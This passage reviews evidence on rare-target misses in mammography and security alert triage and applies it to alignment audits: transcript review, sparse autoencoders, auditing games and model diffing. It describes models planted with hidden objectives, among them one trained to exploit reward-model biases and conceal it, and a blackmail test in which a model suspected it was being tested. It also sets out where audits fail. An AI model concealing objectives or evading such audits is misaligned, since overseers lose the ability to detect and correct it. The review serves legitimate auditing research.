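Fewer than one in 100 women screened has cancer, and that rarity may itself make readers miss cancers. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search pictures somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe's team suggested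 that people who keep correctly answering "nothing there" start giving up each search sooner.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect among working radiologists. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service under fictitious names. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. One of 14 radiologists read each case and did not learn that it was planted unless they tried to file an abnormal report. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours, knowing it was an experiment.

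The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the experiment. All six readers in the later session found the same seven of the 15 cancers that colleagues had missed in the clinic, so at least those seven were visible. Reviewer recall was therefore 88% in the experiment and 70% in the clinic, a drop close to the one from 80% to 60% in the hypothetical audit.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since readers should try harder when they believe a patient is real. But a false alarm also does more harm when the patient is real, and readers in the experiment could call back anyone without frightening a healthy woman. They raised more false alarms in the experiment, 27% against 20%, although the difference was not statistically significant. With only 50 cancers, the size of the effect is also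 uncertain.

Others have questioned whether the effect applies to radiologists. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, had 20 young adults look for tools among pictures of other objects. Those who could not change their answers missed 10% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 31% when 2% did. Those who could press a key to reverse their last answer missed 4% and 10%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many misses were apparently hasty key presses by people who noticed the tool a moment too late. The volunteers took under three seconds a picture, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. A 2003 study of radiologists found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no extra misses of rare lesions even among novices, perhaps because the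 task was easy.

The null result from 2003 can be reconciled with the other findings. That study measured how well radiologists could tell diseased images from healthy ones, and a reader can keep that ability while demanding more evidence before reporting anything. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to distinguish targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, possibly because weak results went unpublished, so the true shift is probably smaller than the average across studies.

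Reluctance to report rare targets has proved hard to correct, though it should be easier to fix than poor eyesight. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one helped, bursts of common targets with feedback on each answer, and that it also raised false alarms. Planting known cases in the stream, a related idea, did no better than double reading in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* describes a simpler remedy. Volunteers had to pick out the item most similar to a target every time, whether or not a target was there, and this sharply reduced the effect. An audit team could similarly ask reviewers to name the most suspicious step in each transcript before giving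 a verdict, but the idea would need its own test because reading a transcript is quite different from searching a picture.

Ranking may also help, because it changes how rare the cases are in a reviewer's pile. Cancer was present in one in 14 of the Swedish mammograms that scored 10, but radiologists found it in only about one in 1,000 of those that scored lower. Partly for this reason, Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the scores, expecting them to call back high-scoring women more readily and the rest less readily. The results fit that expectation, but no group saw the scores without the marks, so the trial did not test it directly.

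The same mechanism could do harm when a real case has a low score. Sánchez cites reading experiments in which radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer. Norwegian data show how often a low score can mislead. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version from the Swedish trial with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers. Some of those were probably not visible at screening, but the upgrade mainly improved the ranking of cancers that radiologists were already finding.

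### What audits lack

According to the interim figures, radiologists in the AI group would have found 208 cancers if they had read only the mammograms that scored 10. The control group's radiologists found 203 by reading every mammogram twice, which took about 14 times as many readings. An audit team that could rank transcripts this well would need few reviewers.

Such a ranking depends on a stable target. Breast cancers look much the same from one year to the next, and Transpara's developers had thousands of confirmed cases to train it on. Misaligned behaviour can change with each new model and with the tasks people give it, and serious cases are rare. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found four incidents, far too few to train or test a ranking. In the Swedish programme, a radiologist also read every low-scoring mammogram, and these readings found 36 of the 244 cancers. No audit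 team can read hundreds of millions of transcripts even once, so the trial is a better guide to dividing reviewers' time among flags than to deciding what to flag.

Radiologists also get later evidence of whether their readings were correct. Biopsies resolve suspicious cases within weeks or months, and interval cancers reveal some of the misses within two years. Later events seldom reveal that a transcript was wrongly cleared, so an audit's measured recall is likely to be too high, for the same reason as the control group's sensitivity and probably by a larger margin.

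Radiologists and transcript reviewers also differ in experience. Twelve of the 16 Swedish radiologists read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, enough to see about 25 to 30 cancers, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. A transcript reviewer might work for years without seeing a confirmed case of sabotage outside an exercise.

The low-prevalence effect may not carry over to transcripts, because these experiments used images. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every answer makes people more reluctant to report rare targets, so the effect may be weaker in audits, where reviewers get little feedback. It could even reverse. In some experiments, people who sorted items one at a time without feedback gradually broadened a category as its members became rarer. A reviewer who sees little real misalignment might likewise start to confirm milder and milder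 behaviour, leading to more false confirmations instead of more misses.

Prevalence also varies within a queue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game whose players had to spot 78 kinds of illegal item. They caught 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, perhaps partly because they had less practice at recognising the rare ones. An audit queue could likewise contain many real cases of flattery and minor rule-breaking, and reviewers who confirm those may still miss the one transcript in which a model disables a monitor. Sorting flags by behaviour before review would group the possible sabotage cases together, so reviewers would at least know what to look for.

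## Alert triage in security operations centres

Axelsson pictured one security officer with other duties. Large organisations now have a *security operations centre*, a team that watches their computers and networks for break-ins and deals with those it finds, or they hire a company to do this. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), from the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, gives ten as the usual number of full-time staff and reports that 79% of the centres surveyed operate day and night.

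Software sensors on the network and on individual machines compare activity with *detection rules*, each of which describes something an attacker might do, such as trying many passwords in a row or contacting hundreds of machines within seconds. A match produces an alert. A central system gathers alerts and other records from all the sensors and uses further rules to combine related ones. Staff write many of the rules and often keep them broad, because a narrow rule misses attackers who change their methods slightly.

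First-tier analysts open an alert, search the records for what happened around the same time, and either close it or escalate it to second- and third-tier analysts for a longer investigation. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may receive no further review. Unlike a mammogram in a double-reading programme, an alert gets a second reader only if the first found it suspicious.

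### Too many alerts to read

SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) gives the example of a medium-sized organisation that receives 4,500 alerts a day. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 750 hours, or about 94 eight-hour shifts without breaks. Alerts arrive seven days a week and most people work five, so the organisation would need about 131 analysts. A team of ten who did nothing else could review 480 alerts a day, or 11%. Reviewers in the hypothetical audit reached a similar share under the loose screen.

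The calculation assumes that every alert takes a person ten minutes, although an analyst who has already seen the same alert forty times that week may close it in seconds. The paper illustrates its preferred solution with software from TandemTrace, which sponsored the work.

Three companies that sell AI tools for security work have published figures on how many alerts nobody investigates. Prophet Security's *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report* covers a 2025 survey. Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* describes Vectra AI's survey of 1,450 security professionals. An article in The Hacker News presents Intezer's 2026 report on 25 million alerts from its customers' systems.

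| Source | Alerts a day | Share not investigated, and the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Prophet Security | 960 | about 40%, "ignored or left uninvestigated" |
| SANS | 4,500 (example) | nearly half, "completely uninvestigated" |
| The Hacker News, on Intezer | about 1,230 | about 60%, "unreviewed" |
| Techzine, on Vectra AI | 2,992 | 63%, "unaddressed" |

Fuchs (2026) attributes the SANS figure to the 2025 SANS survey, along with a finding that two-thirds of teams cannot keep pace, but Crowley's report on that survey contains neither number. In the abstract, Fuchs makes the weaker claim that nearly half of alerts go uninvestigated "in many organizations".

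The other figures differ partly because they count different things. An alert may go unread because nobody had time, or because a rule closed it automatically as harmless, and a respondent could reasonably call both uninvestigated. Ten alerts from one attack count as ten in a centre that lists them separately and as one in a centre that groups them. The mix of respondents also affects the figures. SecurityInfoWatch's *Prophet Security Report Highlights Urgent Need for AI in SOCs* reports that large enterprises in Prophet's survey averaged 3,181 alerts a day, over three times the overall average. Managers and analysts may also answer differently. In its next annual survey, SANS (2026) found that executives and practitioners reached fundamentally different conclusions about how well the same organisation worked. Security Magazine's *52% of SOC Teams Are Overworked, New Report Shows* (2025)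 reports that 59% of the 2,058 security leaders surveyed by Splunk, another vendor, said they received too many alerts, which measures opinion about workload rather than the share of alerts left unread.

Even an "addressed" alert may have received little attention. Vectra's respondents could handle 36% of their 2,992 daily alerts, or about 1,080, and teams spent an average of 2.5 hours a day on triage. If ten analysts each spent that long, they would have had about 84 seconds per alert, compared with ten minutes in the SANS example.

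A company that sells automated triage benefits from a high figure and chooses the survey questions. Respondents may not know the true figure, since 69% of the centres in Crowley's survey compiled their metrics mostly by hand. The surveys are reasonable evidence that many teams leave alerts unread, but not of how many attacks those teams miss as a result.

### Correct alerts about harmless activity

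For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres. The title comes from one lead analyst, who estimated that 99% of their centre's alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them". One survey respondent reported a real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, while another found 50 legitimate alerts in every 200.

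When the researchers asked what counted as a false positive, analysts distinguished two kinds. A false alarm is an alert raised when nothing relevant to security has happened. One client sold a piece of furniture called something like a "drop table", and each sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use. A benign trigger is a correct alert about activity the organisation accepts. For instance, a rule that detects outdated versions of Java may flag hundreds in a company that has decided to keep its old systems. Most of what analysts called false positives were benign triggers.

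Benign triggers are alerts that correctly detect activity the organisation allows, so a more accurate detector would still raise them. To recognise one, the analyst has to know what the organisation allows, and often nobody has told them. One team investigated a surge of unusual traffic that turned out to come from a newly installed security tool. Reviewers in an alignment audit need the same kind of knowledge. If a model breaks into a computer during a test of its hacking ability, a screen would be right to flag it, but the reviewer has to know which computers the test allowed the model to attack.

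In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues measured how common such alerts are. They obtained four years of alerts from the network monitor at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, whose security centre has nine staff. They worked with the centre's analysts to find out what had caused each alert from the last 578 days.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
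|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

Even the 0.01% figure overstates how common successful attacks were, because the 1,114 alerts came from three attacks, one of which produced 1,101 of them. An audit team's precision can likewise look very different depending on whether it counts flags or the separate cases behind them.

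An automatic system blocked the sources of 44.9% of the alerts, which still left about 13,764 a day. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken 287 shifts a day. Nine people clearly did not do this, but the record does not show that they missed many attacks for lack of time. The centre knew of 11 successful attacks during the four years. The network monitor's alerts led staff to seven of them. Users, administrators or other tools found the other four, for which the monitor had raised no relevant alert. In most of these, an intruder used a stolen account to take a little data or send a few emails. Better rules or additional sensors might have caught these four sooner, but spending more time on the existing alerts would not have.

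That evidence has a serious gap, because the list of 11 would omit any attack that analysts wrongly dismissed and never discovered. Some such attacks may be among the 3.4 million unexplained alerts. Yang and colleagues nonetheless call human analysts the bottleneck, based on evidence of delay. In one attack, an intruder entered at 3:42 a.m. through a database account with no password. The first alert came two minutes later, but no analyst recognised the attack until 7:11. In the centre's longer record of 227 attacks, more began outside working hours than during them, but discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 a.m. A later investigation took an average of 53 days in the 28 cases with usable dates.

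### The Target breach

In late 2013, thieves stole details of about 40 million payment cards and personal details of up to 70 million customers from the American retailer Target. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the theft mainly from press reports and expert analyses.

The attackers entered Target's network on 12 November with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor. By 30 November they had infected most of the company's tills with software that copied card data, and they then installed a second program on a Target server to move the data out. A FireEye malware detector sent urgent alerts about this program and sent more when the attackers updated it on 2 and 3 December. Antivirus software had also reported suspicious behaviour on the same server around 28 November. Data left the network for about two weeks,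 starting on 2 December. Target learned of the theft when the Justice Department called on 12 December.

If Target had acted on the first FireEye alerts, it would have had about two days to stop the data from leaving. The company's own account suggests that alert volume was not why its analysts failed to act. Target's chief financial officer testified that its systems logged over a billion activities a day and reduced them to a few hundred events for the security centre (Mulligan, 2014, *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches*). Reviewing three hundred events at ten minutes each would fill about six shifts. Mulligan said that the centre's staff received and evaluated some of the intruders' activity. A spokeswoman told Dark Reading, in *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms*, that the team had decided it "did not warrant immediate follow up".

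In the terms of the effective-recall formula, the screen flagged the case and a reviewer examined it but did not recognise it. Neither Mulligan nor the spokeswoman identified the activity that staff had evaluated, so the FireEye alerts may have been handled differently. According to the press account that Alahmadi and colleagues cite, analysts in Bangalore noticed the FireEye alarm and escalated it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted. Either way, more first-tier analysts would probably not have prevented the theft.

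Too many false alarms may still have contributed. The alert carried the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate staff thought Target's team might have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms often. They had no evidence of how often it did. FireEye's software could also have deleted the program automatically, but Target had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is common, because false alarms make staff unwilling to let software interrupt the business. Low precision can therefore make an organisation depend on human judgement even when its software could respond automatically.

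Analysts cannot always explain that judgement. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) found that working analysts often identified real threats correctly but struggled to justify their decisions with accurate evidence. If a reviewer closes a flag without recording a sound reason, a second reader has little to check and must investigate again.

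### Reducing the number of alerts

Centres can tune a rule that produces too many harmless alerts by narrowing it, raising its threshold or exempting certain machines. Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) argue for improving alerts at the source like this, in addition to filtering them afterwards. Tuning can also improve recall. After an intruder used the Illinois centre's computers to mine cryptocurrency, staff wrote a rule to detect mining, which later caught another user doing the same.

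Identifying benign triggers takes time and local knowledge, however. Yang and colleagues and the centre's analysts had to go through the alerts category by category and sometimes ask users what they had been doing. They found that the most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system and never documented. An exception for benign activity also hides any real attack that looks like it, so somebody has to revisit exceptions when circumstances change.

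Suppressing duplicate alerts reduces reading but can discard evidence. The Illinois monitor combined many scanning alerts from one source into a single summary, which left out the list of machines scanned. As a result, only 52% of the alerts identified a victim. When the researchers restored the missing victims from connection records, the number of alerts rose from 14.4 million to 49.5 million. The centre deletes those records after two years because of their size, so investigators who start later cannot recover the details. An audit team that groups similar transcripts should therefore keep the originals and a link to each.

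Grouping alerts into incidents goes further by combining different alerts that may belong to one attack. The machine that attackers broke into through the database account raised 1,100 alerts in under four hours, while the average machine raised 0.14 in that time. Reading these alerts one by one would have been a large burden, but together they made the machine conspicuous. The three attacks that Yang and colleagues could examine this way all produced rare combinations of alerts. Three cases are too few to show that the method works, but a larger test also succeeded. Roelofs and colleagues (2024) combined weak signals from many alerts at a company with over 50,000 employees and detected all 592 known attacks with two false positives.

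Most centres also prioritise alerts by severity. Intezer's data include low-severity alerts that a team might never open, and nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began as alerts labelled low-severity or informational. On laptops, servers and other individual machines, the share was nearly 2%. The Hacker News article presents this as a dangerous gap of about 54 missed threats a year at an average organisation, which it calculates as 1% of 450,000 alerts. But 1% of 450,000 is 4,500, and the 1% is a share of incidents, not alerts. The figure of 54 would be right if the organisation had about 5,400 confirmed incidents a year, but the article does not give the number of incidents.

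The same result also supports the use of severity tiers. A team that ignored every low-severity alert would still have seen the first sign of about 99% of the incidents, which few screens match. The remaining 1% could matter more than its size suggests if capable attackers deliberately stay below the threshold, or if the incidents that begin with low-severity alerts are the most harmful. Severity tiers also would not have helped Target, since the FireEye alerts were already urgent.

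Intezer also found that a problem can persist after its alert is closed. Its scans of machine memory in 82,000 investigations found 2,600 active infections, 51% of which the original security software had already marked as "mitigated". An audit team that relies on the status in its tracking system could likewise count cases as repaired when they are not.

### AI triage agents

Centres have started giving some of this reading to AI agents, which can search the records and decide whether to close or escalate an alert. AI tools ranked at the bottom for satisfaction in Crowley's 2025 survey. Vectra's respondents said that AI handled 17% of their workload on average.

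Much of the published evidence is thin. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that an agent achieved perfect recall, compared with 75% for fixed rules, but the test had six alerts and the rules missed one attack. Intezer claims 98% accuracy for its own system, but software that closed every alert would be at least as accurate where fewer than 2% of alerts are real.

Tsegai and colleagues, from two American universities and Google, ran a more informative test. They replayed four days of recorded network activity that included a multi-stage attack, and took 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of them from the attack. They compared five common agent designs, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Each agent received one alert and could search the surrounding records before deciding. The best design missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%. Newer models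 might do better with the same designs.

Agents often closed an alert because their searches had returned nothing. One design, which chose each search based on the previous result, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, compared with 30.3% when at least one found a record. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place. Asking agents to check their own work introduced more errors than it fixed. In one design, self-review corrected 16 decisions and made 79 correct ones wrong, and in another it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

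The five designs made different mistakes, so combining them would have caught more attacks. Escalating every alert that any of the designs escalated would have caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts, or 88%, compared with 60% for the best single design. It would also have escalated 143 harmless alerts, so analysts would have had to read 342 alerts, more than a quarter of the total.

The researchers then built a system called AIDA, in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first's private reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. The third agent needs stronger grounds to close an alert than the ordinary designs did. AIDA missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts, about 12 of them by mistake. It did almost as well with a small open model, which suggests that how the work is organised matters a great deal.

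These results probably overstate AIDA's performance. Failures on the test alerts had guided its design, and the attack alerts were unusually uniform. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless alerts in the sample. Someone who knew this could have caught two more attack alerts than AIDA, with no false alarms, by escalating every alert from those two rules.

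The share of real attacks was also far higher than in a working centre, at 18%. If AIDA wrongly escalated the same share of harmless alerts at the Illinois centre, about 1.2%, it would send analysts some 160 false alarms a day. These would greatly outnumber the real attacks, but at ten minutes each they would fill three or four shifts instead of 287. A team of nine might manage that, but the agent would also have to close very few real attacks among the other 13,600 alerts.

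Chen, Long and Wang (2026), in *REFINE*, tried to control that risk at Baidu. As they refined their agent, they let it close more kinds of false positive only if it still caught every high-risk alert in the cases used to improve it. This requirement protects against mistakes on attacks like those in the cases, but it cannot guarantee that the agent will escalate a new kind of attack. They evaluated the system on four types of alert from a real industrial security centre.

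## Audits that search inside models

Some alignment audits search the numbers a model computes while it works, because the model may have an objective that its answers don't reveal. Automated tools can extract an enormous number of candidates for review from these numbers, but most mean nothing to a reader until somebody interprets them. A security alert is much easier to read because it describes an event, and an analyst can often find out what happened by searching the surrounding records.

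### Dictionaries of features

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every token, called an *activation*. A single number in the list seldom corresponds to one recognisable idea, because models spread each idea over many numbers and use each number for many ideas. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite activations in a more readable form. It has a large dictionary of patterns and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them:

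activation ≈ weight₁ × pattern₁ + weight₂ × pattern₂ + …, where almost all the weights are zero

The patterns are the same for every token, but their weights differ. Each pattern is called a *feature*, and it is active on a token when its weight there is not zero. Ideally, each feature stands for one idea. For example, one feature in a small Google model is active on the phrase "so far".

Training an autoencoder produces features without labels. To label a feature, somebody has to look at passages on which it is active and guess what the passages have in common. Parkhamchuk and Payne, who tested ways of automating this work, say that autoencoders produce hundreds of thousands of features per layer. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) report in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* that modern dictionaries contain millions.

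One person spending ten minutes on each feature would need about 83 working years to label a million features. In the hypothetical audit's 200 hours, reviewers would label 1,200, or 0.12%. Language models can do the labelling instead, but Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, which ran a series of small experiments on each feature, cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. At that rate, a million features would cost between $390,000 and $1.7 million, and an auditor would still have a million labels to read.

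### Ranking before reading

Auditors therefore have to choose features before anyone interprets them. The simplest method is to take the most active ones. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI investigator a list of the features most active across 50 generic prompts. One of their test models subtly argued against regulating AI, and in some versions of it, investigators who could only hold conversations never discovered this. The list for that model included features labelled "AI governance and oversight" and "regulatory frameworks". The investigator formed the right hypothesis from these labels and confirmed it by questioning the model. Across the benchmark, though, autoencoders helped only a little. The lists contained many features, and the investigator had to pick out the relevant ones without knowing what it was looking for.

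Chen and colleagues rank features by their effect on the model's answer. They use a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, the cross-layer transcoder, whose features can each write to several later layers. The method compares two versions of a prompt, one that produces the behaviour of interest and one altered so that it doesn't. Each feature then gets a score:

score = sum, over the places the feature writes to, of (change in its activity × what it writes there) · (sensitivity of the answer to that place)

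A feature scores high if its activity changes between the two prompts and the answer depends on its output. Some features matter only in combination, so a refined version also tests pairs of features near the cut-off and promotes those whose combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects.

The researchers tried this on two small models and two simple tasks: working out which person a sentence refers to, and completing the documentation of a computer function. They reduced each model to its top-ranked features and measured how far its predictions then differed from the original model's, so lower figures are better.

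| Task and model | Top 50 features by effect, with pair tests | Top 200 features by activity |
|---|---|---|
| Names, Llama | 1.22 | 1.32 |
| Names, Gemma | 0.82 | 1.18 |
| Documentation, Llama | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Documentation, Gemma | 0.40 | 0.43 |

In all four comparisons, 50 features chosen by effect did better than 200 chosen by activity. Results varied a lot between prompts, so the smallest gap is weak evidence. On the task with names, the 50 features also matched what other methods achieved with 75, which would leave a third fewer features to label. An informal note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) similarly reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer a model's behaviour.

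A short list can still leave out much of what matters. On the task with names, even 200 features recovered only about 43% of the Llama model's preference for the right answer and 55% of the Gemma model's. The bigger problem for an audit is that this ranking needs a known behaviour. An auditor can use it to find out why a model gave a certain answer, but not to search for an unknown objective, because there is no answer to specify.

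### The auditing game

Marks and colleagues designed a test of that harder search. In an *auditing game*, one team plants a problem in a model and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the version built on Claude Haiku 3.5. The planted objective is to get high ratings from the *reward model*, an automated scorer that stands in for human judgement during training. Researchers first trained Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as a bias towards recipes that include chocolate, but one is a bias against telling people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained Haiku 3.5 to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing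 so.

An auditor who notices chocolate in a strange recipe has found a symptom. To win, the auditor must show that the model has learned that its odd habits exploit errors in the scorer.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that four human teams investigated the original model. People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. This is one reason Anthropic built an AI investigator in 2025 that could repeat the game many times. The investigator could talk to the model, search its training data and inspect its features. Working alone under realistic conditions, it won 13% of the time, and it often failed because it stuck to an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another process combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

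That is a large improvement, but smaller than the extra searching might have produced. If each investigator independently succeeded 13% of the time, at least one of four would succeed in 43% of attempts, and at least one of ten in 75%. Anthropic ran "many" investigators, so either they tended to make the same mistakes or the step that combined their reports failed to recognise some correct ones, which would make the review of findings the weak point. The success rates may also overstate how well the method works, because Anthropic used the same game to develop the investigator.

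Anthropic found that both the feature tools and the search of training data were key to winning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the investigators succeeded when the autoencoder's training data included the invented documents and failed when it didn't. The autoencoder may therefore have worked largely as an elaborate way to search for incriminating text. Developers auditing their own model could include such documents by training the autoencoder on the model's data, but an objective that no document describes might have no feature of its own.

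### Descriptions instead of features

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the game again with a *natural language autoencoder*, which describes activations in sentences instead of using a dictionary. It consists of two modified copies of the model. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Researchers train the pair to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, which rewards informative texts. The texts account for 60% to 80% of the variation in activations.

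Investigators with this tool could identify the planted objective without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Typically, the investigator got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read the descriptions of its activations, some of which mentioned known reward-model biases. A conventional autoencoder trained on the same generic text did not reliably help. It had features for single habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The descriptions helped investigators make that connection, although they did not significantly increase the number of habits found.

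Having more data to search can also hurt an audit. In the experiment, investigators who could search only the first-stage training data, which contained the invented documents, did better than those who could search all the data. Those with the later data mostly searched there, apparently because they assumed that misalignment begins late in training. The later data contained no better evidence, and searching it distracted them from the evidence they needed.

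Descriptions remove the need to label features, but they give auditors much more to read. Each covers a single token of the transcript and can run to nearly 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 3,000-token answer could produce up to 1.5 million tokens. Auditors therefore have to sample, and they miss things as a result. In a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the researchers read descriptions of 50 tokens from answers several thousand tokens long. They found fewer signs in those descriptions that the model suspected a test than appeared openly in the answers themselves. More sampling would not have solved this completely, because even the descriptions of tokens right next to the model's written remarks often didn't mention the suspicion.

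The descriptions also sometimes contain false details, such as a king whom the text never mentions, although the general theme is usually right. The researchers put more trust in claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, so a reviewer has to read several descriptions before relying on any one of them.

### Comparing two models

Auditors can also narrow the search by *model diffing*, which compares two models, often the same model before and after some training, and lists the differences. Google DeepMind, whose interpretability researchers have built AI agents for the task, compares it to understanding a large program as a series of small changes instead of a single million-line text. Model diffing can use the models' answers or their activations. Either way, training changes many things at once, and most of the changes have nothing to do with misalignment.

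*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of producing the list of hypotheses. Both start with two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In the first, a language model notes how each pair of answers differs, software groups similar notes, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis. In the second, a third model equipped with a sparse autoencoder reads all the answers. Software picks out the features that are active much more often on one model's answers, and a language model turns these into hypotheses.

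The researchers wrote that checking by human experts would be ideal but does not scale, so they had a language model judge each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. They calculated two figures:

frequency = share of prompts on which the described behaviour appears

accuracy = share of those prompts on which the hypothesis names the right model

The two methods did about equally well on both accuracy and frequency. An auditor needs to see the two figures separately, as a model trained on risky financial advice shows. The hypothesis that this model gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 prompts. An auditor who ranked hypotheses by frequency might never have reached it.

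Hypotheses from the autoencoder were usually more literal. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language-model method found that one used tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method found more use of the "pipe (|) and hyphen (-) characters" that make up a table. Both are correct, but the reader has to work out what the characters in the second are for. Over a long list, that extra step takes up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

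Both methods failed on a model trained to assume that its user is a woman. They reported shorter answers and occasional garbled output, which were real side effects of the training. The researchers later found that the assumption never appeared in the answers, so no amount of reading them would have revealed it. Inspecting the model's internals might have. The accuracy figures did not reflect this failure because they cover only the hypotheses a method produced, not the differences it missed.

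Google DeepMind's agents write their own prompts, so they can search for rare differences and test hypotheses. The researchers ran them 50 times for each pair of models, with up to ten rounds of questions per run. These runs produced nearly 50 findings, from which Gemini 3.1 Pro selected the three most interesting. One was that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide-helpline details when it refused to explain how to make weapons, even if nobody had mentioned self-harm. Another was that Gemini 3 Flash tended to name the heroes of its stories Elias Thorne.

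The findings held up in spot checks, and the agents reported few differences between identical models. But accurate findings are not always relevant. When the agents examined the same model that assumes a female user, they listed several differences that seemed true but missed the planted one. Google DeepMind attributes the miss to the test model, arguing that training had damaged it in more conspicuous ways. But real training also has side effects, and an auditor who asks for the three most interesting differences depends on the ranking model to pick out a dangerous one from the merely odd ones.

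Comparing activations can produce a much clearer list. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), researchers ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through models before and after training on a narrow subject. They averaged the change in activation at each of the first five tokens and translated each average into words the model associated with it. One model had learned to love cats by training only on sequences of numbers. The words for its change included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the sample text had nothing to do with cats.

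Compared with agents that could only question the models, an agent that received such words, along with text generated by exaggerating the change, was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The study covered 33 test models, so this is strong evidence that a short list of mostly relevant candidates makes an investigator far more effective. It is weaker evidence about real audits, because adding unrelated text to the training data removed most of the traces, and companies train their models on very varied data. The study also warns that narrowly trained test models may be unrealistic.

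### What a good label is worth

If auditors search a dictionary by its labels, a wrong label can hide the feature they need. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 labels produced by Delphi, a program that shows a language model passages on which a feature is active and asks it to describe the pattern. They judged that 19 (38%) failed. Seven did not fit the range of text on which the feature was active, three were too unclear or wordy, and two were false. The other seven described the preceding text, although the feature was about what the model would write next. These last errors could matter a great deal in an audit, because the mislabeled features concern what the model is about to do.

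The researchers then compared the labels that Delphi, their own agent and human experts in the field gave to 27 features. They scored each label by giving it to a language model, which had to predict which sentences would activate the feature (*detection*) and whether highlighted words were the ones that activated it (*fuzzing*). The average in the table includes a third score, which was nearly the same for all three sources.

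| Source of label | Detection | Fuzzing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 83.8% |

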